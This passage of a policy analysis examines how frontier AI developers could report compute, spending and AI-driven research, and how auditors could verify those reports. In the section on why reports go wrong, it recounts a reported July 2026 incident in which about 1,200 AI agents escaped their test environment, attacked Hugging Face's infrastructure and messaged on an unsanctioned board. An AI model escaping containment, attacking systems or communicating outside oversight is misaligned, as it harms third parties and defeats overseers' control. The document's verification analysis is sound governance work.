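The evaluator can also schedule the next test. If the current model has been tested and the next one uses the same recipe, effective compute will have doubled when the new run reaches 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At a steady pace, that will be around 30 November. If the new recipe is 1.5 times as efficient, effective compute will have doubled earlier, by about 10 November.

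Spending on inference for research grew tenfold, and its share of the total rose from 2 to 12.5 per cent. That increase is a good reason to test more often and to ask what the AI systems are doing. The breakdown is important because Chan and colleagues' simpler metric, compute's share of research spending, would have risen from 67 to 75 per cent without showing that more than two-thirds of the additional compute spending went to training and experiments.

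The evaluator couldn't conclude that software progress had accelerated. Two annual results give only one growth rate, and detecting a change requires at least two, so the evaluator would need a third report. The evaluator also couldn't conclude that AI caused the fourfold gain, because the developer spent much more on experiments too. Without a price index, the evaluator can't tell how much more compute that money bought. If spending rose 1.7-fold while compute prices fell by 30 per cent, the quantity of compute rose 2.4-fold.

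The fivefold increase in post-training compute is also hard to interpret, because the developer didn't report a post-training reference task. The report also doesn't show whether the new model can help someone make a weapon. Finding that out requires testing the model. In this example, researchers had been using it for about four months when the report arrived. A notice within four business days would have let the evaluator start testing in March.

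### Cost and outdated fields

The reference tasks would be cheap. At $2 per H100-hour and 40 per cent utilisation, the two large runs in the second year would cost about $150,000. Ten attempts at each would cost $1.5 million, or about 0.02 per cent of the developer's research spending. The large task with the developer's own data would cost $35,000 per attempt, so the developer could repeat it every quarter and detect an acceleration sooner.

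Collecting the rest would mostly take staff time, probably a few hundred hours a year per company, judging by the Commerce Department's estimate for its quarterly reports. Chan and colleagues consider compute's share of spending highly feasible to report, because companies already track research costs for budgets and taxes. Time-tracking software and controlled experiments on productivity would be much more demanding, so a regulator could reasonably leave them out of a first version.

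CSET warns that a law can lock in reporting fields that stop being useful. Companies might also become less willing to share information informally once their lawyers had to approve every disclosure. A law could reduce the first problem by stating the purpose of the reports and letting an agency revise the fields each year.

The reference task is harder to update because it is useful only if it stays the same. When the agency replaces a task, developers should run both the old and new versions for at least a year. If the old task showed a twofold gain that year and the new one a threefold gain, the agency would know that part of any later change in the trend came from switching tasks.

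### Trade secrets, rivals and antitrust

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this information secret. Chan and colleagues rate the distribution of a company's compute as highly sensitive because it reveals the company's resources and research productivity. They rate efficiency gains as low to moderate in sensitivity, since leading companies may want to advertise them while laggards may not. Reporting gains on a reference task also reveals less than describing methods, because a developer can report a fourfold gain without explaining how it achieved it.

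Even the number could help rivals, though. A competitor that had improved only twofold would learn that a larger improvement was possible, and if the public-data result had barely changed, the competitor would know to look for better data. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish made a similar argument when he defended removing details from METR's assessment of the company.

IFP thinks such concerns are manageable. It argues that leading companies in the United States and China probably already understand most industry-level technical metrics, and that the public interest in how a particular company automates its research outweighs commercial sensitivity. It makes an exception for some cutting-edge breakthroughs, especially ones that foreign companies don't know about. IFP's argument supports publishing broad trends more strongly than it supports publishing a company's plans for its next training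 run.

Even confidential reports could be stolen, and an agency that held every developer's plans would be an attractive target for spies. The agency could limit the damage by not collecting model weights, code or detailed recipes, none of which it needs to follow the trends in the sample report.

Competition law can also restrict rivals from exchanging sensitive business information. Developers would face less risk if each reported separately to an agency than if they shared plans with one another. The agency would still have to be careful about publishing totals. If only two companies reported, each could subtract its own figure from the total to learn the other's. With three, each could learn the combined figure for the other two.

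### Confidential or public?

Proposals for developer reporting predate the current lists. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt et al., 2024) proposed that developers report safety-critical information to government, industry and civil society. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon et al., 2024) proposed national registries of frontier models that would record details such as architecture, size, training compute and data. Such a registry would help with scheduling tests, but because it records individual models, it would miss most of the research behind them.

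The newer proposals disagree about who should see the information. IFP prefers voluntary publication and opposes a legal mandate for most of these fields, though it would require companies to disclose how they manage the risks. Chan and colleagues suggest reporting several sensitive metrics to governments confidentially, possibly as industry-wide totals. Americans for Responsible Innovation also favours confidential reports, while CSET describes a two-tier system, with detailed reports for the government and more general ones for the public.

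Publication lets outside researchers find mistakes and test different assumptions. Outsiders learned nothing from the Commerce Department's confidential survey of developers in 2024. But voluntary publication lets each company choose what it measures. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* describes two disclosures from the same week in September 2026. Anthropic reported how much research Claude led and said that about 30,000 AI agents were working internally at any given time. OpenAI disclosed six incidents in which its models had behaved in unexpected or concerning ways. Both disclosures were informative, but nobody could use them to compare the companies' progress.

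A two-tier system with mandatory core fields seems the best compromise:

| Field | To the agency | To the public |
|---|---|---|
| Planned large runs | Quarterly, and before each run | Not before the run |
| Training compute by stage | Quarterly | When the developer releases the model |
| Reference tasks | Full results every quarter | Efficiency gain once a year |
| Research spending and staff | Quarterly | Yearly industry totals, if enough companies report |
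| Work that AI does | Quarterly | Yearly summary |
| Major new internal model | Within four business days | When the developer releases it |

This would give evaluators timely figures and let outsiders check the main trends, while keeping the most sensitive plans private for longer. It would also need an agency with the staff to read the reports and act on them. IFP recommends expanding the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing body, to 184 people with a budget of $84 million a year, and considers both figures minimums.

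## Can developers' reports be checked?

A developer's report can be wrong because the developer lied, because it chose a definition that suited it, or because it didn't know the true figure. Suppose a company reports that 20 per cent of its compute goes to making its models more capable, when the true share is 30 per cent. Managers may have relabelled research jobs as customer service. The company may have counted experiments as safety work when they also improve capability. Or its AI agents may have launched thousands of jobs that nobody classified properly. Each problem needs a different remedy, even though the reported figure is the same in all three cases.

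### Why reports go wrong

A developer has the most reason to lie about a figure when something depends on it, such as a legal threshold, a cap on research or a rival's willingness to slow down. It might also exaggerate its progress to impress investors, so a regulator can't assume that false figures are always too low. Stopping false reporting takes evidence that the developer doesn't control and a penalty larger than the gain from lying.

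Penalties for lying do little to stop developers from choosing favourable definitions. In the earlier example of one project under three accounting rules, a developer could report the lowest total, less than a sixth of the highest, without saying anything false. A regulator can set the definition in advance and ask for the components as well as the total, so that others can recalculate the total.

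Developers may also lose track of what their own chips are doing. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes how about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped their test environment in July 2026. Hundreds of them attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board. Even with honest reporting, a compute log would presumably have listed those chip-hours as testing.

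Better records cost money, and if the law punishes only deliberate falsehoods, a developer can benefit from not knowing whether its figures are accurate. But large fines for honest mistakes would encourage developers to report as little as possible. A better rule would require developers to keep detailed logs and estimate the error in each figure, and would penalise those that don't.

### Figures that outsiders have disputed

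The best-known dispute is about DeepSeek's claim that it trained a model for about $6 million. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* recounts how the claim helped persuade people that China had caught up, and how NVIDIA lost almost $600 billion in value in one day.

The $6 million figure seems roughly right for what it covers. Khatri and colleagues' data on DeepSeek-R1-Zero imply about 2.7 million GPU-hours of pre-training, which would cost $5.3 million at $2 an hour. But as Casper and colleagues objected, the figure left out the teacher model, so it would have misled readers who took it as the full cost of catching up.

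The 2026 disagreements over GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score and the size of Anthropic's acceleration were also about what to count.

When an outside estimate contradicts a developer's report, the estimate may be the one that is wrong, because outsiders have to correct their figures too. In April 2026, ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies got more than a third of their compute by remotely using chips in other countries. In November, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* used a new model and put the share at roughly a fifth.

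None of these disputes involved a number a developer had invented. This is weak evidence that developers report honestly, because outsiders rarely have the records to expose a false figure, even though they can often spot a definition that flatters the developer.

### Which inputs leave traces?

Compute is the easiest input to check because it requires physical equipment. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that compute is measurable and that only a few companies have enough of it to matter. It considers it possible to verify the amount and allocation of compute now or in the near future. The table ranks the inputs from easiest to hardest to check. The order is a judgement and assumes that an auditor can enter the company.

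| Input | Evidence an auditor could use | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Purchases, shipments, power use and a count on site | Chips rented through another company |
| Research spending and staff | Invoices, payroll and audited accounts | Shared costs assigned to the wrong activity |
| Total compute used | Job schedules and power records | Differences in how efficiently the chips ran |
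| Purpose of the compute | Job logs, code and interviews | Work with more than one purpose |
| Training data | Samples, token counts and supplier contracts | Data left out of the sample, and differences in quality |
| AI's share of research | Agent logs and interviews | Who had the important idea |
| Algorithmic change | Repeated reference tasks | Methods the developer didn't use in the test |

Hardware may leave traces in the finished model. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which suggests that six leading Chinese models carry the "fingerprint" of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. Chinese companies can get those chips only by renting or smuggling them.

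Data are harder to check because a developer can copy or delete them without leaving anything to count. An auditor could ask for a digital fingerprint of the dataset before training starts, and later draw samples and confirm that they came from the same dataset. This would stop the developer from swapping in a cleaner dataset for the audit, but it wouldn't show that the developer had declared everything it used.

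A new algorithm may be a few lines of code or an idea in a researcher's head, so an auditor usually has to look for its effects. A reference task would show these effects unless the developer hid its progress by using an old training recipe. The auditor could prevent this by taking the recipe from the code of the latest large training run.

OpenAI has suggested another measure, perplexity, and published it for its base models over time, according to thezvi in *AI #197*. Perplexity is a version of the loss that measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. An auditor with access to the models could recalculate it on fresh text, but would also need each model's training compute to tell how much of any improvement came from better software rather than larger runs.

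### Why compute checks weaken over time

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how governments could check one another's compliance with an agreement on AI. It assumes that a well-resourced state might be trying to cheat. Checking such a state is harder than auditing a company, but many of the methods would work for both. The paper concludes that verification is likely to be feasible with enough political will and some cooperation from the monitored countries.

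Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras in data centres immediately. Chips could also report their own location, but that would require tamper-resistant hardware. Scher and Thiergart favour tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and a developer can spread one training run over many sites.

"Compute accounting" is a proposed way to check what a data centre's chips do. The data centre keeps a register of its work, and an inspector verifies as much of it as possible. The data centre then shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run.

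Suppose an agreement limits training runs to 10²⁵ FLOP, and a developer runs 20,000 H100s for 90 days. The chips provide 43.2 million chip-hours, enough for about 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation. An inspector who can explain 84 per cent of the chip-hours can rule out a run above the limit, because the remaining 16 per cent could supply just under 10²⁵ FLOP.

If software improves, a hidden run needs fewer chip-hours to produce an equally capable model. The inspector then has to explain more of the total to give the same assurance:

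| Years after the agreement | Share to explain if software efficiency triples each year | Share to explain if it grows tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 84% |
| 1 | 94.6% | 98.4% |
| 2 | 98.2% | 99.8% |
| 3 | 99.4% | 99.98% |

No realistic audit could account for 99.98 per cent of a data centre's work. The table may exaggerate the problem, because some software gains are smaller in small runs and others depend on a stronger teacher model. But even the threefold rate would soon make the inspector's job very difficult. Scher and Thiergart list algorithmic progress and training spread across many sites among the core difficulties of verification. They think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres, because several groups of about 5,000 chips could together carry out a large run.

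Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress and favours slowing it down, argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) that delaying only large training runs would let unused software improvements build up. A developer could then make a sudden leap when it was allowed to train again. Auditors who want warning of such a leap have to track the compute used for experiments as well as for large runs.

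Several technical tools could make the register more trustworthy. Inspectors could rerun some of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. They could also limit the connections between groups of chips, leaving enough capacity to send text to customers but too little to train one model across the groups. Most of the methods that Scher and Thiergart reviewed needed years of research. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a December 2026 overview, David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, still considered the technical tools not ready for use.

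### Dean and Larsen's compute disclosure

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a four-step system that relies mainly on company records and auditors. They want to slow AI development by moving compute away from capability research, but the disclosures they propose could also be used to track inputs even if no cap were imposed.

**1. The company logs every workload.** For each job, it records the chip-hours used, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, it also includes links to the code and data. For jobs that run a model for customers or staff, it records which model ran, how much text the model processed and whether the company used the results for training. The log also links each job to any agents or further jobs it started, so an auditor could trace an experiment launched by an AI agent back to the project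 behind it.

To classify the work, the company first converts different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. The conversion rate can change the result. Suppose a company uses 100,000 H100s for customers and 40,000 newer chips for research. If each newer chip counts as 2.5 H100s, research takes 50 per cent of the compute, but if it counts as 2, the share is 44 per cent.

AI systems and staff then sort the jobs. Dean and Larsen count work as capabilities work if it makes models more capable at all, even if it also improves safety. Such work includes training, experiments, preparing data and running models to support any of these. The company also estimates how much compute was idle.

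In many cases it is still unclear which activities count as capabilities work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, think it is much better to include harmless work by mistake than to miss work that speeds up AI progress. They would also ignore disputes about activities that use very little compute. Ignoring them makes sense for a cap on compute, but an evaluator looking for new methods can't ignore small jobs, because a breakthrough can come from a small experiment.

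**3. Publish the shares.** Dean and Larsen suggest a disclosure every two weeks. It would include the conversion rates, the method, an error estimate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company classified as non-capabilities work, with larger projects more likely to be chosen.

Their example shows the shares before and after a company moves compute away from capability research. The "after" figures come from the version that Larsen and Dean (2026) posted on the AI Futures Project's blog:

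| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, with results used for training | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers, other | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguards that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The 1 per cent in the "after" column is inferred from the published total of 20 per cent for capabilities. The shares are illustrations, not measurements from a real company.

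The example includes no separate figure for running models inside the company, though Dean and Larsen define that category and the log would record it. Publishing that figure would help fill the gap in public data on inference compute for research.

**4. An auditor verifies the disclosure.** According to Lifland, the auditor has to confirm both that the compute in the log was used as the company claims and that the company isn't using compute outside the log.

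### How accurate could the audit be?

Random sampling is a good way to check the log. Suppose 10 per cent of the compute classified as non-capabilities research went to capabilities work. A sample of 30 projects would include at least one misclassified project 96 per cent of the time. If only 2 per cent was misclassified, the chance would fall to 45 per cent. Both figures assume that the auditor recognises a misclassified project, which may be difficult from a short description.

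Samples can't reveal work that is missing from the log. Dean and Larsen say their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under strong pressure to evade a cap. A company might use outside compute or describe capabilities work as something else. Staff could also gradually start classifying work more generously without intending to deceive anyone.

Dean and Larsen claim that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent, even under strong pressure. The estimate is untested, and they say they aren't very confident in any given detail of their proposal. If they mean 6 per cent of all the company's compute, a reported capabilities share of 20 per cent could really be 26 per cent, which is almost a third more. A company under the 15 per cent cap they discuss could also reach 21 per cent, exceeding the cap by 40 per cent.

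An error of 6 per cent could also hide a very large training run. For a company with the equivalent of a million H100s, that error would amount to 60,000 chips. Over 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation, those chips could perform about 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, well above the threshold in California's law. But the same error would matter much less to an evaluator watching for a jump in research compute from 20 to 40 per cent. Without a cap, the company would also have less reason to cheat. The basic version might therefore be good enough to follow trends, even though it couldn't enforce a slowdown.

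*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that totals such as training FLOP can't rule out secret development and calls for evidence of individual workloads. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, describes how to collect such evidence without exposing trade secrets. Devices on the data centre's network record the traffic, and the inspector receives only a digital fingerprint of each record. The inspector later picks records at random for the company to open in a secure environment. If the company has changed a record, its fingerprint won't match the one the inspector holds.

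Cryptography can also prove which model produced a particular answer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a prototype that Anthropic built with collaborators. In a test on a Meta model with 400 billion parameters, it took about 72 times as much GPU capacity as ordinary use. Proving every answer would be far too expensive, but proving one in 10,000 would add only about 0.7 per cent to the cost. An evaluator could use this to confirm that customers were getting the model it had tested. The proof wouldn't show how the developer had trained the model or what its other chips were doing.

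An alternative is to give companies less reason to misclassify their work. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests making companies publish nearly all the code and results from compute reserved for safety research. If a company used that compute to make its models more capable, its rivals would benefit too. But companies might then avoid safety experiments on their most advanced models, because publishing the code could reveal how those models work.

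### Penalties and whistleblowers

California's SB 53 relies on a principle that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called "trust but verify". In their Carnegie report on putting the law into practice, Ziosi and colleagues explain that because companies have much of the expertise, they design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them. Government bodies are then supposed to verify the companies' claims.

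California's SB 53 is weaker on verifying developers' reports than on requiring them. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance, and that enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Ziosi and colleagues support the law as a first step but say California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing AI.

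The penalties are small for companies of this size. Lawmakers cut the maximum fine for a violation from $10 million to $1 million before they passed SB 53. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $9 billion on research and development compute in 2025, or about $1 million an hour. If a company had a one in ten chance of being caught, the expected fine for a violation would be at most $100,000. The EU's maximum fine of 3 per cent of worldwide turnover is a much stronger deterrent.

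SB 53's ban on false statements also exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. This protects companies that make honest mistakes, but it could reward those that avoid looking too closely at their own figures. Requiring companies to keep proper logs would reduce that problem. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, finds a similar weakness in state incident-reporting rules, which don't specify what evidence developers must keep about safety incidents.

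Whistleblowers can reveal things that aren't in the logs, such as an instruction to relabel a project. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective and could help verify many kinds of claim. The AI Futures Project suggests they might be enough to verify how a company uses its compute if the penalties for lying were harsh, though it would prefer auditors with extensive access as well.

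SB 53's whistleblower protection is too narrow to be a reliable check on developers' reports. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments limited who qualifies and that lawmakers removed contractors altogether. Because the protection is meant for risk-management staff, it may not cover an engineer who maintains the compute logs. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* argues that whistleblowers would have to show a foreseeable and material risk, when a good-faith concern is normally enough. A false compute figure might be important without meeting that standard.

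Employees may also have a lot to lose by speaking up. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Elon abandons Trump, but AI marches on* (2026), nearly 600 Anthropic employees are estimated to have made more than $100 million each from stock options when the company went public in November 2026. Someone whose wealth depends on the share price has a strong reason to keep quiet about a problem that could lower it. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* reports signs that better federal protection for employees who speak up could attract large majorities in both parties.

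### Auditors and financial disclosures

California has started to build a system of outside auditors. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes two recent laws. SB 813 creates a framework for organisations that independently assess AI systems, and AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. In November, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that would require independent testing and verification throughout a model's training, development and use. The recommendations would also let the state cap the use of AI to build its successors, which would give companies more reason to understate that use.

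An auditor who visits once a year would struggle to follow agents that launch new jobs every hour. Evaluators who work inside a company, with access similar to an employee's, could question staff and compare a report with the original logs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed this arrangement in September 2026, and OpenAI has since agreed to allow some form of it.

These evaluators need to be independent, not just well informed. The pool of experts is small, and people in it move between institutions. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives SB 53's incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Such moves spread expertise, but an auditor who hopes to work for a developer may hesitate to criticise it.

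Financial reporting offers a partial model. After accounting scandals at companies such as Enron, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made chief executives and chief financial officers personally certify their companies' accounts. It also restricted the consulting work auditors could do for the companies they audited. Similar rules for compute reports would make it harder for executives to blame a false figure on someone else and give auditors less reason to please the company.

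Emissions reporting shows why definitions and test conditions matter. Companies that follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol report emissions from their own operations separately from those of their suppliers. Without that separation, a company could appear to cut emissions by outsourcing its most polluting work, much as an AI developer could appear to need less compute by using another company's teacher model. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed laboratory tests because their software detected the test and reduced emissions only during it. Researchers discovered the difference by testing cars on the road. For the same reason, an AI auditor should choose which jobs to inspect without warning and compare them with normal operations.

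Dean and Larsen recommend that companies first include the compute disclosure in their SB 53 safety frameworks. A large developer that broke its commitment to report accurately could then face the law's penalties. Dean and Larsen would move the disclosure as soon as possible to a channel with more serious liability, such as financial reports or a stronger regulation. They expect chief executives and boards would then check the figures more carefully themselves.

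Anthropic's stock market listing makes the financial route more practical, because a listed company has to report regularly to investors and can face lawsuits if it misleads them. But securities law mainly covers information that matters to investors. A company might misstate how much safety research it does by enough to worry a regulator but hardly affect its expected profits. Regulators would therefore need to require audited compute figures, based on a common definition, instead of relying on companies to decide that investors need them.
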